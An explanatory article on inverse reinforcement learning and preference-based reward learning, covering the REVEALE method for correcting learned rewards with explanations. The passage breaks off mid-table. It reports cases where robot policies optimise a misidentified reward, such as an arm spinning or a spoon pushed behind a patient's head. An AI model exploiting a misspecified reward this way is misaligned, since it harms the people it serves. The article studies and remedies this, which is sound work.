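# Correcting rewards learned from demonstrations and rankings with explanations and oracle feedback

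## Why rankings and demonstrations can teach the wrong reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from evidence such as how they drive or which of two robot motions they prefer. It is part of reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, tries actions in an environment and gradually settles on those that bring the most reward. A reward function gives each state of the environment a number for how good it is. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent produces by acting, and its reward is the sum of the rewards of those states. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training a policy means searching for one whose trajectories have high reward.

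A programmer can write the reward function for a board game in one line, but nobody knows how to write down everything that matters in driving or in helping a patient to eat. Hand-written rewards have often produced behaviour that their designers did not want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. The true reward is the reward function that the person intends. In simulations, researchers write down the true reward, hide it from the learner and use it afterwards to check the result.

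However, many reward functions usually fit the same evidence, and a learner can pick one that agrees with every example but rewards the wrong feature. Researchers have therefore begun to ask people for a second signal about why the behaviour is good, such as an explanation, a written reason or a record of where the person looked. The formulas that learners use to fit demonstrations and rankings show quite precisely what these leave undetermined, and therefore what the second signal has to supply.

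### Fitting a reward to demonstrations and rankings

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each stretch of road by features such as road type, speed and number of lanes, and took the reward of a state to be a weighted sum of its features. A trajectory's reward is then the weights $w$ times the trajectory's feature counts $f_\tau$, and the model of a demonstration is

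$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w^\top f_\tau)}{Z(w)}$$

In words: the probability of a trajectory is e raised to the power of its reward, divided by $Z$, which adds up the same quantity over every trajectory that the driver could have produced instead. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. The name comes from the principle behind the formula. Of all the distributions that reproduce the drivers' average feature counts, this one has the greatest entropy, which is to say that it adds no further preference among routes. (The formula holds where actions have certain outcomes; for chancy environments there is an approximation that multiplies in the probabilities of the outcomes.)

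The learner adjusts the weights by gradient ascent. For each feature, the gradient is the drivers' average count minus the count that the current weights predict, so learning stops when the two agree. At that point the learner does as well as the drivers did, whatever their real weights were. But Ziebart and colleagues call recovering the weights themselves "ill-posed", because many sets of weights, including all zeroes, make the demonstrated trajectories optimal. Their guarantee covers behaviour in the environment of the demonstrations, but not what happens when someone uses the weights in a different city.

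A reward that makes demonstrations look nearly optimal also ties the learner to the demonstrator's skill. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, got round this by starting from trajectories ranked from worst to best, none of which needs to be good. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network $R_\theta$ that outputs a reward for each state, and adds these up to get the trajectory's reward $R_\theta(\tau)$. The training loss runs over all pairs in which trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$:

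$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R_\theta(\tau_i) - R_\theta(\tau_j)\right)}$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two totals into the probability that a person prefers trajectory $j$. The ranking loss is small when the network gives the preferred trajectory the higher total. If the two totals are equal, the probability is one half and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. The pair adds about 0.05 if the preferred trajectory leads by 3 and about 3.05 if it trails by 3. A single strict ranking is therefore enough to rule out the all-zero reward, which is a problem in learning from demonstrations.

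T-REX compares random snippets of the ranked demonstrations, so a few demonstrations yield thousands of training pairs. On simulated walking robots and Atari games, policies trained on its rewards often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues concede that a network could overfit the rankings, and they attribute its good behaviour to the large number of pairwise constraints, but this explanation holds only if the constraints differ from one another.

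T-REX returns a single reward function and no measure of how many others would have done. B-REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, proposed a year later, keeps a probability distribution over reward functions:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\beta\,[R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j)]\right)}$$

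The posterior probability of a reward function $R$, given the ranked data $D$, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of all the observed rankings if $R$ were true. β expresses confidence in the labels. At zero, the rankings are assumed to be random, and as β grows, the labels are assumed to be closer to infallible. To reduce computation, B-REX first trains a network to summarise states in a small set of features, freezes it, and then samples only the weights of a linear reward on those features. It can draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods had to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward, which limited them to small problems.

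### A car, a human and two dogs

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives an example in which these formulas cannot determine the intended reward. A self-driving car learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for a human crossing the road with dogs. Dogs without humans are rare, and none appear in the recordings. The data therefore fit each of four rules: stop for humans only, for humans accompanied by dogs, for humans or dogs, or for any object, including plastic bags. The intended rule is to stop for humans or dogs.

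Let $h$ be 1 in a state where the car drives on with a human in its path, and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ be the same for a dog. The reward of a state is $w_h h + w_d d$. The driver's intended weights are $(w_h, w_d) = (-2, -1)$, so driving on is bad in both cases but worse with a human. In the training data, the human and the dog always appear together, so both features have the same count $n$ within each trajectory. The trajectory's reward is therefore $(w_h + w_d)\,n$, which depends only on the sum of the weights.

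The table compares the intended weights with three other sets. Its last column gives the Bradley-Terry probability, with β = 1, of a typical training label, which ranks a trajectory in which the car stopped above one in which it drove on once.

| Weights (human, dog) | Human and dog together | Dog alone | Probability of the training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1), intended | −3 | −1 | 0.95 |
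| (−3, 0) | −3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| (−5, +2) | −3 | +2 | 0.95 |
| (−2, +1) | −1 | +1 | 0.73 |

The weights (−3, 0) have exactly the same likelihood as the intended ones, on this pair and on every other pair in which human and dog go together. But they give a dog alone a reward of 0, so a car that gains anything by arriving sooner will drive on. The weights (−2, +1) have a lower likelihood, since a sum of −1 separates the trajectories less sharply, but they also put every training pair in the right order, so they would get a perfect score on a check that counts correctly ordered pairs. The wrong sign does not in itself lower the likelihood. The weights (−5, +2) reward the car for driving at dogs, and they fit as well as the intended weights.

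More pairs of the same kind cannot distinguish (−2, −1) from (−3, 0), because each new pair multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor. Mahmud and colleagues observe more generally that additional trajectories from the same source may add no new information about the reward. They call the set of reward functions that order every training pair correctly the data-consistent reward set, and reward ambiguity is a measure of its size. If both weights lie between −5 and 5, the candidates form a square, and the consistent ones fill the half where the weights sum to less than zero. The first ranked pair rules out the other half, and later pairs do not shrink the set any further.

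Maximum-entropy IRL has the same tie if humans and dogs appear together on every route open to the driver, because $Z$ sums over all of those routes. When the two features have equal counts, each gradient update changes $w_h$ and $w_d$ by the same amount, so the difference between the weights never changes. If training brings the sum of the weights to −3, a learner that starts at (0, 0) ends at (−1.5, −1.5), while one that starts at (−1, +1) ends at (−2.5, −0.5). In B-REX, the prior plays the role of the starting point. If the prior is bell-shaped and treats the two weights alike and independently, the rankings narrow the posterior for their sum but leave the posterior for their difference identical to the prior. The full posterior at least shows this uncertainty, but training a policy on only the single most probable reward loses that advantage.

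A trajectory with a dog and no human would distinguish between these weights. If the driver ranks stopping above driving on in that situation, the label has probability 0.73 under the intended weights, 0.50 under (−3, 0) and 0.12 under (−5, +2). After ten such labels, the intended weights are about 45 times as likely as (−3, 0). But someone has to foresee that the data lacks cases with a dog and no human, and then record a car driving at a dog.

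### What happens when a policy trains on such a reward

A tie between two weights does harm when the learner breaks it the wrong way. The most systematic evidence that learners often do so comes from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target; in Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which they used to label the preferences. To get trajectories of varied quality, they added different amounts of random action to an expert policy. They then trained a small network with the ranking loss on 52,326 distinct pairs per task, tested it on pairs from unseen trajectories, and trained policies on the learned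 reward for a million steps. For comparison, they trained policies on the true reward in the same way. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Learned reward: test pairs ordered correctly | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

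A weak training algorithm could have produced the same success rates, so Tien and colleagues also scored both sets of policies with the learned reward. The failing policies scored higher in all three tasks, with 45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher. The policy search had therefore worked, because it found behaviour that scores very highly under the learned reward. In Reacher, that behaviour is the arm folding up and spinning.

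In Feeding, the learned reward goes wrong because of a single feature. Almost every training trajectory approaches the mouth from in front of the face, where the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth carries the same information as the distance. The network learned to use the signed difference. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows again but the signed difference keeps falling, so the learned reward keeps rising and the robot moves the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head. As with the human and the dog, two quantities agree throughout the data and disagree just outside it. Training a policy makes the problem worse than a chance encounter with a lone dog would, because the search for high reward steers the agent towards states where the learned reward is too high.

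In the follow-up experiments, some remedies worked in one task and failed in another. Performance in Reacher improved almost in step with the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and velocities, that the researchers removed. Removing inputs did not help in Feeding, because the true reward uses spoon position. In Itch Scratching, neither more data, nor a larger network, nor error-free labels produced a policy that could scratch, but adding an input that signals a completed scratch improved performance drastically. Test accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality throughout. With simulated labelling errors, reward networks with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks trained on less data with 98.5 per cent.

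Tien and colleagues' study shows that a learned reward can be useless even when the data set is large and test accuracy is high. It does not measure how often this happens, because they chose the three tasks to show the failure and used simulated labels in place of human ones. The successes of T-REX are evidence that many learned rewards extrapolate well.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the same failure in small grid worlds built to provoke it. In three of the six tasks, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples die down when the agent stands still. On trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, so a reward for calm water fits the data. In the other three, the misleading cue is the position of the goal or the colour of the object to fetch, and it holds in 90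 per cent of training episodes but fails at test time. The paper's remedy, IMPEC, keeps a distribution over reward networks, selects for ranking the trajectories that would reduce its uncertainty most, and sorts them into one complete order.

In the task with lava to avoid, average true reward rose from 8.7 with standard preference learning to 17.7, and the spread between runs shrank from 12.8 to 2.0. Most of the difference came from how many of the five runs relied on the false cue. Every method did badly in the task of going to a particular door. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical support as not particularly strong. Choosing comparisons well helps only if some recorded trajectories break the link between the false cue and the true reward. Here, the trajectories in which the agent halts away from the goal do that. The car's recordings contain no such trajectory.

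Later work has found this failure in other settings. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests it in text, using a reward model (a language model trained to score answers) that has to pick the odd one out among five foods. The paper reports that a model trained on, for example, lists of four fruits and one other food does well on such lists, but often falls to chance, one in five, on lists built around another kind of food. The model has probably learned to pick whatever is not a fruit, and that rule fits nearly everything in a list built around vegetables.

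*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner replication. A simulated robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes, and in each training task the larger cube always has the same colour. The researchers train a reward with the ranking loss and then swap the colours. In the picking task, accuracy on unseen pairs falls from 98 per cent to 54. When the network works from camera images, accuracy falls from 83 per cent to 17, far below chance, which means the network has learned colour and usually scores the wrong cube higher. In the pushing task, accuracy only falls from 100 per cent to 99 when the network receives size and colour as numbers. The data are equally ambiguous in both tasks, so whether the network learns size or colour depends on details of the task and the input that nobody chose for that purpose.

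Hwang and colleagues also tested the claim about more data directly. A reward network trained jointly on picking and placing ordered 57 per cent of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly after 200 comparisons per task, 60 per cent after 1,000 and 69 per cent after 2,000. The setting allows some improvement because the larger cube is red in one task and blue in the other. But 69 per cent is still far below the 95 per cent that the network reached on unswapped pairs after 1,000 comparisons per task. With a written reason attached to each comparison ("the cube is larger"), one version of their method reached 91 per cent on the swapped pairs after 2,000.

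### Reading a learned reward feature by feature

Test accuracy cannot distinguish the weights (−2, −1) from (−3, 0), but inspecting them can. A neural network has no such pair of weights to inspect. The nearest substitute is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributes to the reward at a particular state. Mahmud and colleagues use three forms of it in REVEALE, their method in which a person judges a learner's explanations.

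A gradient explanation is the derivative of the reward with respect to each feature, including its sign. It shows how much the reward would change if that feature increased slightly and everything else stayed the same. For the car, the gradient is the pair of weights, and it is the same in every state. For a human with two dogs, a scene in the training data, a learner with the weights (−3, 0) would return −3 for the human and 0 for the dog. The zero shows what the car would do if it met a dog alone, even though no recording includes that situation.

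A saliency map takes the absolute value of that derivative, which removes the sign. The intended weights and the weights (−2, +1) therefore both give scores of 2 and 1, so a person looking only at the saliency map would approve a reward function that favours driving at dogs. The weights (−3, 0) and (−5, +2) can still be distinguished from the intended weights, because the first pair gives scores of 3 and 0 and the second gives 5 and 2.

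LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) samples states near the one in question, computes their rewards, fits a linear regression to the results and reports the coefficients, all without using derivatives. For a linear reward such as the car's, the coefficients match the gradient. For a curved or jagged reward function the two can differ, because LIME averages over a neighbourhood while the gradient describes a single point.

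All three forms are local, so they can miss an error elsewhere, as a one-dimensional version of the Feeding task shows. Here $x$ is the spoon's position, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth and is $-|x|$, while the learned reward is $-x$. In front of the mouth, both have the derivative −1, so an explanation at any state from the usual training trajectories would look correct. Behind it, the derivative is +1 for the true reward but still −1 for the learned one. Attribution exposed the dog problem from a familiar scene because the car's reward is linear. With a nonlinear reward, somebody may have to ask for an explanation at a state where the error shows.

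Gradients can help diagnose reward networks. Tien and colleagues plotted the gradients of their Reacher reward over time (they call the plots saliency maps, though they keep the sign) and found small positive values for the speeds of the arm's joints. Fast states with high reward were slightly overrepresented in the training data. A small weight multiplied by a very high speed gives a large reward, which is why the arm spins.

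An attribution helps a learner only if someone can judge it. In much of this literature the judge is an oracle, a source of feedback that the researchers assume is always right, usually a program that knows the true reward. For Tien and colleagues, the oracle supplies labels that always favor the trajectory with the higher true reward, which amounts to setting β to infinity. For Mahmud and colleagues, an oracle explanation is the exact attribution that the intended reward would produce, and they expect that outside simple domains it will be hard to collect from people. Perfect labels would not help the car, because the labels in the example are already perfect and all four rows of the table agree with them. A perfect gradient explanation at a single state, however, would give both weights.

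The extra information has to depend on something about the two weights besides their sum. A comparison can provide this if it separates the features. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot sorts features by whether its teacher's demonstrations conveyed them well, left them underspecified, or showed them to be irrelevant to the task. The robot then generates pairs of trajectories that differ in the underspecified features and asks which one the person prefers. For the car, that would mean simulating a dog on an empty road, which would avoid endangering a real one.

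A statement about reasons can rule out wrong weights without any new trajectory. If the driver says that a dog alone is a reason to stop, $w_d$ must be negative, which eliminates (−3, 0), (−5, +2) and (−2, +1). The weights (−1, −2) are still possible, but they would make the car spare the dog before the human. To exclude them, the driver also has to say which of the two matters more. Fixing the exact values requires a number. For example, if the human counts twice as much as the dog and the sum is −3, only (−2, −1) is left.

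## The REVEALE method: a tester approves, supplies or ranks explanations

In REVEALE (reward verification and learning using explanations), the learner uses states that occur in the recordings to explain the reward it has inferred, and a tester judges the explanation. Mahmud and colleagues expect the tester to recognise which features make a state good or bad, but not to know which situations the recordings lack. Without an explanation to judge, a driver who wants to say that a dog alone is a reason to stop must first think of a dog on an otherwise empty road. A tester who sees that the learner has given the dog a weight of zero can object without imagining that situation.

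### How the loop runs

REVEALE starts from ranked trajectories and a set of verification states taken from those trajectories. A program can pick these states at random, or the tester can pick ones that seem critical. B-REX turns the rankings into a posterior distribution over reward functions, and the learner adopts the most probable one. The algorithm, which Mahmud and colleagues call ILV (iterative learning and verification of reward), then alternates between a verification phase and an improvement phase.

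In the verification phase, the learner reports the reward of each verification state together with a feature attribution. Suppose the car's learner has learned the weights (−3, 0). For a state in which the car drives on with a human and a dog in its path, it reports a reward of −3. That reward is correct, so a tester who looked only at it would miss the error, which is visible in the attribution of 0 to the dog.

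If the tester approves an explanation, ILV stores it as though the oracle had supplied it. A tester who disapproves writes down the exact attribution that the intended reward would produce, if they can. If they can't, the learner draws another reward function from the posterior and uses it to explain the same state, and the tester says which of the two explanations is closer to the right reasoning. If the tester cannot decide, the learner can offer more alternatives.

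In the improvement phase, the learner recomputes the posterior from the trajectory rankings and all the feedback so far, adopts the most probable reward function, and returns to verification. The loop stops when the tester approves the explanation at every verification state. Mahmud and colleagues contrast REVEALE with earlier work on value alignment verification, which could detect a misaligned reward but not repair it.

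*REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, gives the loop as pseudocode that also stores the best reward function so far, scored by how well it fits the rankings and how well its explanations agree with the feedback. This fallback is useful because a strict tester may never approve everything, and then the loop has no natural end. The tester may also decline to answer.

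Approvals are stored as oracle explanations, so a careless approval has a lasting effect. Saliency maps hide the sign, so the tester would approve the weights (−2, +1), and the loop would stop there. Gradient explanations show the sign and prevent this mistake. But a tester who approves (−1.9, −1.1) as close enough also tells the learner to keep that ratio from then on.

The choice of verification states matters mainly for nonlinear rewards, because a linear reward has the same gradient everywhere.

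### Hard constraints for a linear reward

Two sets of reward functions describe what the loop is looking for:

$$\Delta(D) = \{R : R(\tau_j) > R(\tau_i) \text{ for every ranked pair } \tau_i \prec \tau_j \text{ in } D\}$$

$$\Delta(X) = \{R : \text{the tester approves the explanation of } R \text{ at every verification state}\}$$

$\Delta(D)$ is the data-consistent reward set, and $\Delta(X)$ is the explanation-consistent reward set. Mahmud and colleagues count any reward function in both sets as a solution, and they call the one closest to the person's intent optimal. In the car example, the weights (−3, 0), (−5, +2) and (−2, +1) belong to $\Delta(D)$, as do the intended weights. If the tester insists on the exact gradient, only (−2, −1) also belongs to $\Delta(X)$.

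The learner combines the two kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid D, C) \propto P(C \mid R)\, P(D \mid R)\, P(R)$$

Here $C$ is the stored feedback on explanations, and $P(D \mid R)$ is B-REX's product over the ranked trajectories. For linear rewards, $P(C \mid R)$ is a constant if $R$ satisfies every constraint in $C$, and zero otherwise.

The constraints need a way to measure how far apart two explanations are. Write $X_R(s)$ for the explanation of $R$ at state $s$, and $\delta$ for the distance. An oracle explanation $X_O(s)$ gives the constraint

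$$\delta(X_O(s), X_R(s)) = 0$$

so the learned reward must explain the state exactly as the oracle does. If the tester ranks explanation $X_1(s)$ above $X_2(s)$, the constraint is

$$\delta(X_1(s), X_R(s)) < \delta(X_2(s), X_R(s))$$

so the learned reward's own explanation must lie nearer to the one that the tester preferred. For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues compare explanations by cosine similarity. As a distance, one minus the cosine is 0 for two attributions that point in the same direction, 1 for two at right angles and 2 for opposites. It ignores length, so (−2, −1) and (−4, −2) count as the same explanation.

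Feedback on explanations only removes reward functions that violate the constraints. The rest keep the relative probabilities that B-REX gave them.

However, if the tester ranks the wrong explanation higher even once, the hard constraint can give the intended reward a posterior probability of zero, and no number of later correct answers will raise it. In B-REX, the constant β allows for some wrong trajectory rankings, but the hard constraints have no equivalent. The paper's analysis assumes that all the feedback is correct.

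### Training a network on its explanations

When the reward function is a neural network, the constraints no longer define a simple region of its weights, and sampling a posterior under many hard constraints is very slow. The workshop paper therefore softens the constraints. Each answer from the tester multiplies the probability of a reward function by a factor that is larger the better the reward function's explanation agrees with the feedback. The paper then raises the product of these factors to the power λ. With λ = 0, the explanations have no effect and the method reduces to B-REX or T-REX. With λ = 2, each answer counts as if the tester had given it twice.

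Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a training loss for a network $R_\theta$:

$$L(\theta) = L_D(\theta) + \lambda\, L_E(\theta)$$

$L_D$ is the ranking loss of T-REX. $L_E$ is the explanation loss, and its form depends on the feedback. With oracle explanations it is the total distance between what the oracle supplied and what the network produces:

$$L_E(\theta) = \sum_{X_O(s) \in C} \delta(X_O(s), X_{R_\theta}(s))$$

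With ranked explanations, the learner has no target to copy. Let $\delta_1$ be the distance from the network's explanation to the preferred one and $\delta_2$ the distance to the rejected one. The loss is then

$$L_E(\theta) = \sum_{X_1(s) \succ X_2(s)} -\log \frac{e^{-\alpha \delta_1}}{e^{-\alpha \delta_1} + e^{-\alpha \delta_2}}$$

Mahmud and colleagues adapt this loss from the triplet losses of representation learning, which train a network to place an item nearer to a matching item than to a mismatched one. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with distances in place of rewards. If the network's explanation is equally far from the preferred and rejected explanations, it adds 0.69 to the loss. The loss falls as the network's explanation moves towards the preferred one or away from the rejected one. The constant α sets how strongly a difference in distance affects the loss.

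The idea of adding a penalty for wrong reasons to an ordinary training loss comes from image and text classification. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained classifiers on a sum of three terms. One was the usual penalty for wrong labels, and another kept the network's weights small. The new term took the derivative of the classifier's output (the summed log probabilities of the classes) with respect to each input feature and penalised its square wherever an annotator had marked the feature as irrelevant:

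$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n} \sum_{d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not matter in example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training and 55 per cent in the test. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the same network matched its performance on digits without squares, where its test accuracy was 96 per cent.

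That experiment also shows why λ is hard to choose. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. But if those data contain the same misleading square, a network that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues instead raised λ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons were roughly equal. An error of a factor of ten in λ made little difference, but a much larger λ outweighed the labels and reduced the network to random guessing. REVEALE has the same problem, because weights that ignore dogs would score perfectly on held-out rankings from the car's recordings.

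REVEALE requires more information about derivatives than Ross and colleagues' method, which only pushed irrelevant ones towards zero. They limited it to this because a classifier's derivatives should be small for examples far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be. They left specifying whether a feature should count for or against a class to future work. But a reward function's slope has a meaning at every state, so an oracle can supply its sign and size for every feature. This is practical for a handful of named features, but with raw pixels the oracle would have to judge thousands of derivatives, each for a pixel that Ross and colleagues describe as hard to interpret individually.

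Their paper also contains an alternative to REVEALE's way of generating explanations for the tester. Two draws from a posterior can be nearly identical, in which case ranking them gives little information. Ross and colleagues trained a series of classifiers, penalizing each one for relying on the features its predecessors had used most, and proposed that an expert pick the one with the best reasons. On the digits with grey squares, one extra round restored normal accuracy without any annotation, although some later classifiers relied on the squares again.

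In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also add a squared attribution penalty when they train vision models and language models of up to 32 billion parameters. They measure attribution along directions inside the network rather than on its inputs, and each direction represents a concept such as an applicant's gender. They note that a penalty with a finite λ may not enforce the constraint exactly. In REVEALE, too, a network can finish training with a low total loss and still give explanations that the tester would reject, which is one reason to verify again after each update.

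### Differentiating a gradient

To lower the ranking loss, the learner works out how the reward changes with the network's weights. A gradient explanation is already a derivative, that of the reward with respect to the features of the state. To lower the explanation loss, the learner has to work out how that derivative changes with the weights, so it differentiates a second time:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \left( \frac{\partial R_\theta(s)}{\partial s} \right)$$

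This is trivial for the car, because the gradient is the vector of weights, and increasing a weight by 1 increases its entry in the gradient by 1. It is more complicated for a network, even one with a single hidden unit. Let the network's reward be $R(x) = a\, g(bx + c)$, where $g$ is the activation function, the nonlinear function the unit applies. The explanation at $x$ is the slope $ab\, g'(bx + c)$. Changing $a$ or $b$ alters the slope because both are factors in it. Changing $c$ alters the slope only through $g'$, so the learner gets information about $c$ only if $g$ has a nonzero second derivative.

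REVEALE's networks use the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where standard software also sets it to zero. A reward function made of these units has straight pieces. The explanation loss can change the slope of a piece, but gives no information about where two pieces should meet. In the one-dimensional version of the Feeding task, the true reward rises in front of the mouth and falls behind it. If the learned reward peaked in the wrong place, an explanation loss at a state just behind the mouth would tilt the whole piece containing that state, and only the ranking loss could move the peak directly.

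Such double differentiation is older than either method. Ross and colleagues credit Drucker and Le Cun, who in 1992 penalised large input gradients to improve generalisation. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, explains that modern software makes the calculation easy, but that the architecture and activation function can strongly affect the optimisation. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) reports experiments on a related penalty, which applies to gradients with respect to a network's weights instead of its inputs. Giving ReLU an artificial second derivative made that penalty work better, and removing the second derivative of GELU, a smoother activation function, made it work worse. These experiments don't show how much ReLU hampers REVEALE, but a smooth activation function would be easy to try.

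LIME avoids the problem, because its regression coefficients are weighted sums of rewards, and ordinary first derivatives are enough to train on them.

### What the feedback can settle in theory

Mahmud and colleagues prove four propositions about linear rewards. Proposition 1, on the loop's correctness, is that as β grows without limit, the posterior probability of every reward function outside the two consistent sets goes to zero. The proof assumes that the tester would approve any reward function that satisfies all the stored constraints. This is true with an oracle explanation but not always with ranked explanations. Suppose the tester has ranked (−1.5, −1.5) above (−3, 0). The weights (+1, −3) satisfy that constraint and order every recorded trajectory correctly, but no sensible tester would approve a positive reward for continuing to drive at a human. The loop avoids returning such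 a reward because it does not stop until the tester has approved every explanation. The guarantee therefore applies to a loop that has finished. If the tester runs out of time and the loop stops early, it could still return (+1, −3).

According to Proposition 2, a single gradient explanation from the oracle removes all reward ambiguity, because the gradient of $w^\top \phi(s)$ with respect to the features $\phi(s)$ is $w$. Under cosine distance the explanation fixes only the direction of the weights, but multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the order of the trajectories or the best policy. Mahmud and colleagues present this as the ideal case, but it leaves little to learn, because an oracle who can state the gradient of a linear reward has given the reward function, and the ranked trajectories add no information.

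The proposition also assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of the features the learner has. If the driver cares about something that no feature records, such as whether a dog is on a lead, even a perfect oracle has no way to report it. If the reward is nonlinear, one gradient gives its slope at only one state.

Ranked explanations demand much less of the tester, and Proposition 3 estimates how many the learner needs. To reduce reward ambiguity by $x$ per cent in expectation, it suffices to rank

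$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

randomly generated pairs. Behind the formula is a halving argument. With cosine distance, each ranked pair draws a flat boundary through the origin and rules out all the weights on one side. If every boundary removes half of what the previous ones left, $k$ pairs leave $1/2^k$. Four pairs are then enough to remove 90 per cent of the candidates, and seven to remove 99 per cent.

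Mahmud and colleagues take the halving from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), which derives it for ranked trajectories by assuming that the boundaries eliminate all wrong reward functions equally often. But wrong weights close to the right ones are harder to eliminate than distant ones. If the angle between the two sets of weights is φ degrees, a randomly placed boundary separates them with probability φ/180. A comparison therefore always eliminates weights that point the opposite way, but it eliminates weights 18 degrees off only one time in ten.

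Averaging over all directions gives the mean share of wrong candidates that remains. With two weights, this mean is exactly $1/(k+1)$. The table compares it with the halving formula for two weights and for five.

| Ranked pairs | Halving formula | Random pairs, five weights | Random pairs, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16% | 25% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 12.5% |
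| 10 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 9.1% |

With two weights, a learner would need 99 random pairs to remove 99 per cent of the candidates, whereas the formula gives seven. Many of the remaining candidates are close to the intended weights and do little harm, but the car's main error is also hard to remove. The weights (−3, 0), which ignore dogs, lie only 27 degrees from (−2, −1), so they remain after seven random comparisons about one time in three.

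Mahmud and colleagues note that explanations may not be random vectors in practice. In the loop they come from the posterior, which can be an advantage. Suppose the learner draws both explanations evenly from the directions that are still possible and updates after every answer. The boundary then always falls among the remaining candidates. With two weights, each answer leaves 7/12 of them on average, and nine answers remove 99 per cent of the directions that the trajectory rankings left open. The proof gives a similar number, seven, but for a different reason. The gain shrinks if the learner asks about many pairs before it updates, as ILV does when several verification states fail at once, because later answers in a batch may rule out directions that earlier ones already ruled out.

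Proposition 4 concerns saliency maps. If an oracle gives only the absolute values of $d$ weights, up to $2^d$ combinations of signs remain possible. For the car, the scores 2 and 1 leave (−2, −1), (−2, +1), (+2, −1) and (+2, +1). The proposition does not account for the trajectory rankings, which require the weights to have a negative sum and so eliminate the last two. But (−2, +1) remains, and because cosine distance ignores length, the learner can scale it up to (−6, +3). Those weights sum to −3 and fit the rankings exactly as well as the intended ones.

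Training a network on saliency maps can even reinforce a wrong sign. If the learner starts with a weight of +0.5 on the dog and the oracle's score is 1, the quickest way to reduce the mismatch is to raise the weight to +1. To reach −1, the weight would have to pass through zero, where the mismatch is larger than at the start.

### One ranked pair in the car example

Proposition 3 counts constraints that each reward function either meets or breaks. The triplet-style loss is also lower for some of the remaining reward functions than for others. In the car example, suppose the learner has the weights (−3, 0) and draws (−1.5, −1.5) from the posterior as an alternative. The tester's intended weights, (−2, −1), are at a cosine distance of 0.05 from (−1.5, −1.5) and 0.11 from (−3, 0), so the tester prefers (−1.5, −1.5), the explanation that takes the dog into account.

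The ranking was fairly close. If the intended weights had been (−5, −2), so that a dog counted for 0.4 of a human, a program that ranks by cosine would have placed (−3, 0), which ignores dogs, above the explanation that mentions them. A person would probably have preferred the one that mentions dogs, which would have broken the assumption that tester and learner measure similarity in the same way.

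As a hard constraint, the tester's answer requires $w_d$ to be less than about 0.41 times $w_h$. This rules out (−3, 0), (−5, +2) and (−2, +1), and the intended weights just satisfy it. The trajectory rankings left a half-circle (180 degrees) of possible directions, and the answer reduces this to 112.5 degrees. But 45 of those degrees belong to weights that are positive for the human, and the hard constraint does not distinguish these from the intended weights.

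The next table gives the triplet-style loss for the same answer, with α = 1 and one minus the cosine as the distance. Each weight vector in the table sums to −3, so they all have the same ranking loss.

| Weights (human, dog) | Distance to preferred explanation | Distance to rejected explanation | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
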